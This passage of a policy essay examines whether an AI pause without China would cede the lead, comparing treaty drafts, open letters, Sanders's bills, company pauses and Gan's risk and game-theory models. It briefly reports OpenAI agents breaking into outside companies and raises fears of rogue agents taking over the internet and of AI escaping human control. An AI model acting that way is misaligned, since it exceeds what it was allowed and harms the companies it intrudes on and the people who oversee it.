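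Yudkowsky's position is more clearly conditional. In the passage Alexander quotes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that a country should stop AI research alone and fall behind. They want enough major powers to say they are willing to halt worldwide, so that no country is "placed at a disadvantage" by agreeing. A government following this advice would announce that it was willing to stop, but would continue its AI research until enough of the others had said the same.

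Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the objector that a unilateral pause is a bad plan, but for a different reason. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, whoever built it. A halt in one country would leave that danger in place, so they see a unilateral pause mainly as useless, while the objector thinks it would give China an advantage. However, a government's stated willingness to halt is not much to rely on, because a government can announce it without accepting any inspectors, and the passage does not address how anyone would find out if it had lied.

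### Two detailed plans

That November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, published a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the book's argument and the Statement on Superintelligence, and writes out what a prohibition might look like as a treaty, with a commentary on each article. It presents its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

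They accept the objection's main factual claim, estimating that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would also fail, probably within a couple of years, when the next closest country reached the frontier. The agreement therefore has to cover every country eventually. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with influence over AI development. Keeping the council small would make it easier to change the rules quickly.

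The agreement limits training by the number of elementary operations in a run:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is prohibited.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, no approval is needed.

This limit is much stricter than a freeze at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Developers could not train either model from scratch again under these rules, but people could keep using the finished models. PauseAI's limit of 10^25 is ten times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

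Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, which they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and on past trends the amount required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Single discoveries can speed this up: they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. They want the restrictions to be narrow enough to spare safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

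Most of the checking would concern chips. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and move any group larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would check the research rules through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The United States and China could each verify compliance themselves, because neither is likely to trust a report from the other.

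Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join because the United States and China have, and because members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They describe increasingly forceful measures for countries that stay out. Only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions if they seemed to be working towards superintelligence. If these measures failed, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The draft has a separate article on what it calls Protective Actions, and another on resolving disputes so that members rarely need them.

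These measures are designed for use against a country that stays outside a coalition the United States and China have both joined. They would work much less well against China itself. An American-led group could still restrict chip exports to China, as the United States does now, but that would be a different arrangement from the one in the draft. Scher and colleagues do not suggest that the United States should stop training in the meantime, and they write that if only cautious countries stop, the others will continue towards superintelligence. If China refused to join, the agreement would therefore not come into being.

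They acknowledge that this outcome is a real possibility. As of mid-2025, they judged that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt that might last for decades. They propose building up to one in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence between countries. They list giving up the American lead in AI among the downsides, so on this point they and the people who warn about China disagree only about whether a halt is worth that loss.

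The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation in the form of a detailed scenario. In the scenario, developers would have built superintelligence in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. The project considers this outcome plausible enough to aim for but does not predict it.

The plan would slow development, whereas MIRI's draft would mostly stop it. LessWrong readers described a scenario in which AI progress comes mainly from more computing power, while governments deliberately hold back improvements in algorithms. Research ideas would be public. One reader instead wanted secrecy rules, security clearances, and officials from the US and China constantly present in each other's labs. Another objected that if the two governments alone learned of a very efficient method for building superintelligence, each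 could use it secretly, and the deal would survive only if both were too frightened to try. A reply defending the plan argued for openness because restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

The project also included a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would try to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years. In the discussion, the project acknowledged that Plan S might be better. Plan A is more modest partly because it allows for failure. According to one reader's summary, the project expects the slowdown treaty to collapse eventually and the arms race to resume, so Plan A would use the time to get research on controlling AI ahead of research on making it more powerful.

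Such a scenario starts by assuming Chinese cooperation, so an objector can accept everything in it and still doubt that China would cooperate. For this debate, it only confirms that another prominent group of advocates envisions China slowing down together with the United States. The announcement doesn't suggest that the United States should slow down alone if China won't.

### A request to prepare

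The 1,224 signatories of the July 2026 employee letter ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They say that society may need the option to buy time. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, though the letter is the easiest of these texts to mistake for a pause proposal. The blogger thezvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

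The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested the signatories might have been thinking of the regulatory climate, since the government had recently forced Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend or delay new models. thezvi considers the caution deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was already necessary. He adds that many opponents immediately ignored this distinction.

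The signatories' comments range widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently need a coordinated international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed despite opposing a stop and promised to fight a permanent one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, argued that everyone has to coordinate because nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. The letter makes a milder version of Gao's point, describing each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The fear behind the "China will win" objection is thus one of the letter's main reasons for requesting an international effort.

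(One unofficial count, from the evening of 28 July, put the signatories at about 4% of the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and close to 10% at Anthropic. They include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the letter carries more weight than the percentage suggests.)

If China refused to take part, the United States would have spent some effort on tools without stopping anything, so the "China will win" objection barely applies to this request. A reader might still worry that the government would later use the tools on American companies alone. That would be a reason to specify in advance when the government may use them, which the letter leaves open. Soares welcomed the letter's acknowledgment that society might need to buy time, but he thought phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers imagine ordinary security problems when many signatories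 had the end of human control in mind.

### The texts compared

| Text | Who must stop | Is China named? | How compliance is checked | What happens if others refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | No | "Verifiable", with no method given | Governments impose a moratorium, with no word on which ones |
| PauseAI's proposal and FAQ | All countries, by treaty; individual countries urged to start now | Yes | International agency, inspections, chip tracking | No single country may veto the process (2025 version); no fallback if China declines |
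| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in the passage Alexander quotes | Enough major powers that nobody who stops falls behind | No, only "major powers" | Not covered in the passage | A country need not stop until enough others are willing |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Anyone developing superintelligence | No | No provision | No provision |
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | All countries, led by the US and China | Yes | Chip tracking, monitored facilities, interviews, national intelligence | Export controls, then sanctions, then disruption |
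| Plan A, July 2026 | The US and China, by slowing down | Yes | Not covered in the announcement | Not covered in the announcement |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nobody yet | No | Tools still to be developed | No provision; nobody has stopped |

Three of the seven texts name China as a party, and the same three are the ones that try to describe a policy in detail. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* and Krueger's sequence follow the same pattern, and Krueger has pointed out that the United States does not pause alone at any step in his. The texts that leave China out are mostly open letters, where each added detail might put off potential signatories. This helps explain why the two sides misunderstand each other, since advocates have the treaties in mind, while many members of the public have probably seen only a letter or a headline about one.

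Failing to say what happens if China refuses is a bigger problem in some texts than in others. The draft agreement cannot operate without both the United States and China on its council, so it protects the United States from pausing alone even though no article covers a Chinese refusal. A national ban inspired by the Statement on Superintelligence would lack that protection unless Congress added it. An objector can fairly ask the statement's signatories what they would want if China refused, but should not assume the answer. Some would want the ban to wait for China and others would want it at once, and the signature count does not show how many hold each view.

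Polling figures have the same limitation. PauseAI cites support for a pause among 64% to 69% of the American public but doesn't say whether those people had a national or an international pause in mind. Someone who wants a treaty with China and someone who wants American companies to stop tomorrow could both have answered yes. The figures are therefore poor evidence that the public would accept a pause without China, and only slightly better evidence that it would insist on Chinese participation.

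Alexander's challenge to name someone has become easier to meet since March 2026. The best candidate in these texts was then PauseAI's advice to individual countries, which accompanies a demand for a treaty. Senator Sanders has since introduced a bill for an American freeze that does not depend on the treaty with China he has also asked for. "Almost nobody" is still accurate for the organisations that have drafted detailed proposals, but Sanders is an exception among legislators.

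## The case for one country or company stopping first

PauseAI demands a treaty, but it also tells individual countries that they "can and should" pause now. It singles out the United States, and California in particular, as the home of nearly all the leading AI companies. The text is dated October 2024, and a copy saved in May 2026 still includes this advice.

The group wants the United States to pause before there is a treaty, though it doubts the pause would last without one. It does not say how long the United States should wait for China to join, or whether it should restart if China has not joined after, say, six months. If California alone ordered the pause, extending it would be even harder, since a state cannot sign a treaty with China.

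Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, goes further when speaking for herself. When asked whether the clause amounted to advocating a unilateral pause, she gave two reasons for stopping first. She thinks everyone has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do, which is essentially the SURA position that Scott Alexander rejects. She also thinks a unilateral pause would be safer than no pause, because other countries imitate American frontier research and would take longer to make the same discoveries themselves. She called this second reason her personal view and said she was careful about what positions her organisation takes.

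The two reasons for stopping can lead to different policies if China overtakes. A country or company that stopped out of duty would have no reason to restart, but one that stopped to make the world safer would have to reconsider whether its pause still did that, and might want to resume.

### Sanders's bills

Bernie Sanders called for American restraint at least four times between March and December 2026, and none of the calls, as reported, depended on China acting too. In March he introduced a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. The halt would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That law would have to ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in the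 gains, and that data centres do not raise electricity prices or harm the environment. Congress could easily take years to agree on such a law.

Under the moratorium, companies could still train new models in the data centres they already have, so it is not quite a pause in the sense used here. But it would stop their compute from growing in the United States, which would hold them back more each year. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

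The bill would ban sales of AI chips and other computing hardware to any country without similar protections, including China, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The ban might slow a global race, but the press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), claims that it would stop one. If Huawei is as far behind Nvidia as Anthropic believes, losing American chips would hurt China badly, but the United States already restricts those sales, so the bill would add less than it seems to. The press release also cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporters of slowing down. Both had said they would want other countries to slow down too, but the bill does not include that condition.

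The September bill, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, comes closer to a pause on frontier AI. It would pause advanced development until the new federal department has written its rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

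For someone worried about China, the ban matters more than the pause, because it has no end date and may apply to systems well short of superintelligence as most people understand the word. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify their own functions. A strict regulator might apply these definitions to systems near today's frontier. American companies would then have to stop there permanently, while Chinese companies could continue.

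The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating AI companies, but it does not address what China would do in the meantime.

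Sanders argues that a superintelligence that escaped human control would be a problem for all of humanity, whichever country built it. This supports stopping American companies first as long as they are the most likely to build it. The case for stopping them first weakens as Chinese companies catch up, since by the same reasoning a Chinese system would be just as dangerous.

Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but did not endorse the ban. He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders repeated the demand in a Senate speech on 2 December, in which he called AI a national emergency (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls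 AI a 'national emergency'*).

He also pointed to November's midterm elections, in which voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres (Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Those votes are poor evidence of public support for a pause without China, because people can oppose a local data centre over noise or electricity bills.

### The surgical pause

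A more cautious form of unilateral pause is called a "surgical pause". The leader keeps developing AI until dangerous systems are close, then stops for slightly less time than its lead to work on safety. With a seven-month lead, for example, it might stop for five months and restart two months ahead. Supporters want the pause to come late because safety researchers learn more from more capable models, and because time is most valuable just before the danger arrives.

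The claim that a country pausing alone gives up the lead largely doesn't apply to this plan, since the pause ends before the rival catches up. The plan also fits Shulman's advice to save the lead for when it is most needed. No one else has to agree to it, although the leader could pause for longer if others joined.

The plan requires the leader to know when dangerous AI is close and how far ahead of its rival it is. If it stops too early, it wastes its lead, as Shulman warned, and if it stops too late, the dangerous system may already exist. If it overestimates its lead, the rival overtakes it during the pause. Supporters recommend caution about both the date and the length of the pause, but that means pausing earlier and for less time, which would provide less safety than the plan is meant to.

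The available lead also depends on who stops. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stops alone can pause only for the length of its lead over the next American company without falling behind. If the US government stopped all of them together, the pause could last as long as the country's longer lead over China.

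### Companies that pause alone

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. This commitment applied regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic weakened it in February 2026, and under the new policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

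The new policy resembles a surgical pause, because Anthropic would stop only when it had a sufficient lead. It does not cover periods when companies are closely matched, which is when they are under the most pressure to cut corners. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely does not solve this problem, because a company can believe that safe AI is possible and still lack adequate safeguards for its next model.

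Sanders relied on such promises in August 2026, when he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He cited Anthropic's 2023 commitment, even though the company had changed it six months earlier. IBTimes UK's *Sanders Warns AI Bosses To 'Stand by Your Words'* reports that he also cited Meta's promise to stop if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce, and OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at a similar threshold. He argued that AI had reached that point and told the companies to pause. The passages quoted there and in Common Dreams' *'It Is Not Too Late to Avoid Disaster'* contain no condition about foreign competitors.

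OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer, though neither stopped all frontier development. After its agents broke into outside companies in July, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

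In the autumn, Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. It gave the company time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, while Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

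The competitors that matter most during a six-week pause are other American companies. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the pause would erase half of that lead, but only an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. The national lead might not shrink at all, because it depends on the best American model, which another company could supply while Anthropic waited. The "China will win" objection is therefore weak against a brief pause by one company. But such a pause also improves safety only to a limited extent, because the other American companies keep going.

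Amodei thinks that a company can influence its rivals by acting first. He calls this a "Race to the Top," in which a responsible practice attracts recruits and sometimes customers, so other companies adopt it too. Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators before anyone else had promised to, and Amodei notes that a White House accord later recommended similar steps across the industry. This is some evidence that companies can lead by example. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and a rival might respond to a pause by trying to win the paused company's customers and overtake it.

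Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a company has really paused. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The post does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its October share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic has since agreed to independent assessment by the nonprofit METR, which might be able to confirm such dates. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two new models in November.

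### Gan's model of pausing alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare a unilateral pause, a mutual pause and an open race. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes the numbers as illustrative and does not claim to estimate the real risks.

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. It starts when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one country's AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the leader would need 18 months to get from start to end at full speed, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI on the way, even without a rival.

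The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is how capable the AI is, "speed" is how fast that capability is rising, and S is the amount of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having systems of that capability in use. The second is the danger of training stronger ones. Adding up λ over the whole period gives a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

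A pause removes the second term while it lasts and gives safety researchers time to increase S. At the normal rate, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. In the pauses compared here, the leader also moves compute from capability research to safety research, which speeds up safety progress.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe worldwide |
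|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

A leader that pauses alone for a year gets nearly all the benefit of a mutual pause of the same length. This is partly because the follower spends that year catching up to where the leader stopped, and in the model the follower's work creates no danger until it gets there. When the pause ends, the leader restarts with much more safety knowledge and gets through the most dangerous stage first.

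The advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. If the leader paused alone, the follower would overtake it after 12 months, which is twice the original lead because the follower learns less from a leader that has stopped. Two countries that both comply can pause for 24 months and reduce the risk to 7%, about a quarter of the lowest level the leader can reach alone without losing its lead.

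In this model, if the leader paused for 36 months while the follower kept going, it would fall behind but still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6. It could catch up because its research is more than seven times as fast as the follower's at equal capability. This would only partly reassure an American worried about China, because the follower might use its temporary lead for military or political gain.

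These results favour the surgical pause more than the advice to stop immediately. In Gan's model, the leader pauses when AI can already automate the engineering work behind its own development, so the results don't cover a country that uses up its lead earlier. They also depend on where the follower's progress comes from. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to learn from it would catch up in 4.4 months, so a year-long pause would be far too long.

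The model's most questionable assumption is that the danger from both countries ends when either one reaches the final milestone. Gan suggests this could happen because the winner might intervene to protect everyone. Without this assumption, the follower keeps developing AI and creating danger after the leader finishes, and the risk with a 24-month mutual pause is 79% instead of 7%. The small difference between 29% and 27% is therefore weak evidence that pausing alone is nearly as safe as pausing together.

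Gan also tests ways of hampering the follower. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, extends the leader's longest safe pause from 12 months to 13.5 and lowers the risk from 29% to 24%. A chip export ban like the one in Sanders's March bill could make a lone pause somewhat safer if it slowed China that much. The pause would still need a time limit, which neither of his bills contains.

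Some rules that slow the leader without stopping it raise the worldwide risk when the follower is racing. One rule sets a ceiling on the monthly risk and slows development just enough to stay below it. Another requires researchers to use an AI model from several months earlier when they develop the next one. Without the follower, the ceiling would lower the risk from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule would lower it to 68%. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%, and the older-model rule raises it to 87%.

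Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are already highly capable and dangerous. The follower can then catch up, so two countries have very dangerous systems at the same time. Spreading the delay out works much better. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the risk falls to 41%, even though the follower keeps racing.

The AI Futures Project's proposed legal ceiling on risk has a safeguard against this, because the US government would loosen it if China sped up, whereas Gan's ceiling stays fixed. The older-model rule resembles the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants US law to require. We can't tell from the model whether a wait that short would backfire, but lawmakers should ask how far Chinese companies would get while American ones waited.

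## Can a country offer to pause without exposing itself?

Offering to pause does not in itself use up a country's lead, as pausing alone would. The "China will win" objection concerns the period when one country has stopped and its rival has not, and whether an offer creates such a period depends on its terms. Some conditional designs never do, while others create a short one between the first country's step and the rival's response.

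How much a gap like this matters depends on its length and on what the rival can do with it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say which capability China would lead in, by how much or for how long. He would worry about a Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect or counter, but not much about China moving up one place on a leaderboard. By that standard, the United States would lose little by waiting a few weeks for China's answer while it is about seven months ahead, but could lose a great deal by waiting a year.

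### Why both countries race without an agreement

A simple game in Gan's paper on pauses shows why good intentions are not enough. Two countries each choose whether to pause or race. Each values survival at 1 and strategic control, roughly the upper hand over the other, at 4. They split control equally if they make the same choice, and a country that races while the other pauses gets all of it. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 0.1 if both pause, 0.2 if one races and 0.4 if both race, and a catastrophe destroys the value of both survival and control.

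A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Racing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. With the United States and China as the two players, the full table is:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | US 2.5, China 2.5 | US 0.6, China 3.2 |
| US races | US 3.2, China 0.6 | US 1.0, China 1.0 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. Both countries race and get 1.0 each, although they could have had 2.5 each by both pausing. The objector is right about this game, because if the United States pauses alone, China will race and the United States will get 0.6, the worst result in the table.

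Gan chose these numbers as an illustration and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The result also depends on how dangerous it is for one country to race alone. Gan does not report what happens if the chance of catastrophe in that case is 0.35 instead of 0.2, but his formulas give 0.65 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.45 for racing alone and 0.65 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.45 for pausing alone. The other two payoffs stay the same. A country that is certain its rival will pause then does slightly better by pausing too (2.5 against 2.45). Racing stops being dominant once the risk passes 0.34, and above that level an offer to pause, if believed, can be enough to get the other country to pause as well.

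But pausing alone is now even worse than before, and by the same arithmetic a country should pause only if it is at least 92% sure that the other will. If one country racing were as dangerous as two (0.4), the threshold would be 67%. The result also may not hold for the weaker country. If China expected 40% of the control instead of half, a mutual pause would be worth 2.14 to it and racing alone 2.45, so it would still prefer to race alone.

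This helps explain why the people most frightened of AI are often the most hopeful about an agreement. They think a country that raced alone would probably lose control of its AI, so a government that recognized this would have little reason to cheat. People who think developers can keep control see a large reward for cheating and expect China to see it too. Their disagreement about whether China would keep an agreement may therefore be mostly about whether developers can control AI.

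A conditional agreement can help even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. Suppose the pause starts only when both countries accept it. Each country gets 2.5 if both accept, and 1.0, the value of the race, if either refuses. On these terms, making the offer cannot leave the United States worse off than staying silent. Gan's agreement works this way. The leader proposes terms, the follower accepts or refuses, and a refusal returns both to the race. Each country would still be tempted to accept and then cheat, because cheating while the other pauses is worth 3.2, more than the 2.5 from a mutual pause.

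### A treaty that waits for named countries

Governments can write this condition into a treaty by naming the countries that must ratify it before it binds anyone. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere took effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all ratified it. If an AI treaty named the United States and China in the same way, neither would be required to pause alone, which is the outcome the objector fears.

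A pause treaty should require only a few countries to ratify it before it takes effect, since any one of them could block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named countries to ratify it, and it is still not in force three decades later because several of them, including the United States and China, never did. A pause treaty could start with two countries and add others while their pause holds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a pause by those two alone might last a couple of years.

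Some risk remains between signing and ratification. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose before ratifying it, so the United States might come under pressure to slow down while China was still deciding whether to ratify. Negotiators could avoid this by stating that neither country has to slow down before the treaty takes effect, or by arranging for both to ratify on the same day.

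Each country would also have a reason to rush before the limit began, so that it would start the pause further ahead. In 1958, all three nuclear powers of the time ran series of tests in the months before they stopped testing. A similar rush to train stronger AI systems would not expose the United States to China, but it could bring on the danger that the treaty was meant to prevent.

### "I will if you will"

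A treaty can take years, but a company or government can make a conditional pledge in a day. David Krueger's sequence, as quoted in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, starts with such pledges from company leaders. These pledges would not expose the United States if each company agreed to stop only when all its major competitors did, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, because no company would have to stop first. If American companies agreed to stop once their American competitors had, the country would be exposed until China stopped too. Krueger rules out a pause by the United States alone, so he presumably wants the pledges to depend on Chinese companies stopping as well.

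None of the best-known statements by chief executives in 2026 makes such a pledge. After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman endorsed a goal but did not commit OpenAI to stop if others do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closer when he said he would want other countries to slow down too. thezvi presumes that Amodei would oppose even a pause that included everyone.

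A useful conditional pledge would specify which other companies must stop, what they must stop doing, and how anyone could verify it. Otherwise the company that made the pledge can always claim that its condition has not been met. Requiring every company to join lets the least willing one block the pause, but any company left out could overtake those that stop. Even willing companies could wait for each other indefinitely unless someone set a date for the pause.

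Companies also have to consider competition law, which may treat an agreement to hold back products as collusion. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Rival AI companies have already reciprocated on a small scale, with OpenAI quickly matching Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. thezvi calls the commitment excellent, but reports that the companies have not fully kept it, because they have intellectual property to protect and found full access expensive and annoying. This does little damage in the case of evaluator access, but if two countries fell short of a pause in the same way, each might conclude that the other had cheated.

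### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan is the most prominent of these designs, and its three steps expose the United States to very different degrees.

In the first step, each frontier company lets in evaluators who check that it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. This step doesn't require anyone to slow down, so a company that takes it alone mainly risks its trade secrets.

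In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. China is not a party, so the United States is exposed from the day the limits take effect. Amodei accepts this exposure but limits it. According to Bauschard, who quotes and summarises him, the democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. The step is therefore a limited unilateral slowdown, much like a surgical pause spread over a longer time.

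The American lead over China looks too short to give Amodei the time he wants for making AI safer. He writes that "even an extra year or two" of this work could greatly reduce the risk, but by his own estimate the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he hopes to widen it over the next three to five years with chip export controls, better security and measures against the theft of models. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the whole internet. If he is right about both, much of the extra lead would arrive after the time when he most wants to use it.

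Gan's model gives some support to protecting the lead first. In the model, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If better security halved the rate of this learning, the leader could pause for 15.2 months instead of 12 without being overtaken, and pausing for the full 15.2 months would lower the worldwide risk of catastrophe from 29% to 18%. This is a bigger gain than from slowing the follower's own research by a quarter.

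In the model, slowing down also exposes a leader much less than stopping does. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed. A leader that kept just 0.9% of its compute on capability research would stay in front if both countries' research capacity grew at the same rate. At 0.5%, with a quarter of its compute on safety, it would fall behind after about 20 months. Even a leader that stayed in front would see its lead shrink, leaving less time for a full pause later. Gan inferred the 81% from his assumptions about the lead and did not measure it. If Chinese companies depend less on American work than this, the United States would have to keep moving considerably faster.

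The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, which the United States would negotiate before anyone relied on it. Kumari reports that Amodei wants any such agreement to be either strongly verified or so limited that breaking it would not bring an existential military advantage. He would start with a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder agreements would cover testing for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A broad limit on the rate of AI development would be harder still, because the incentive to break it could be enormous.

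Starting with narrow agreements is a sensible way to limit exposure. If China promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and secretly did not, the United States would have lost little by testing its own. But the safest agreements to try also slow AI the least. They might build enough trust for a larger deal, but they would not replace one.

Amodei says the steps do not have to come strictly in order. A government worried about exposure could therefore ask China to slow down (the third step) before limiting its own companies (the second). He also wrote in his November essay that the United States should maintain export controls while it negotiates. The controls would protect the American lead, but they may make the offer less attractive to China. The state-backed Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s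 calls to slow AI*. Bauschard warns that if the American lead became overwhelming, Beijing might think it was running out of time and act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI.

### Pauses that wait for danger

Another group of proposals would let development continue until something alarming happened. In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory set out its conditional treaty more fully in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Above a threshold of computing power, developers would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

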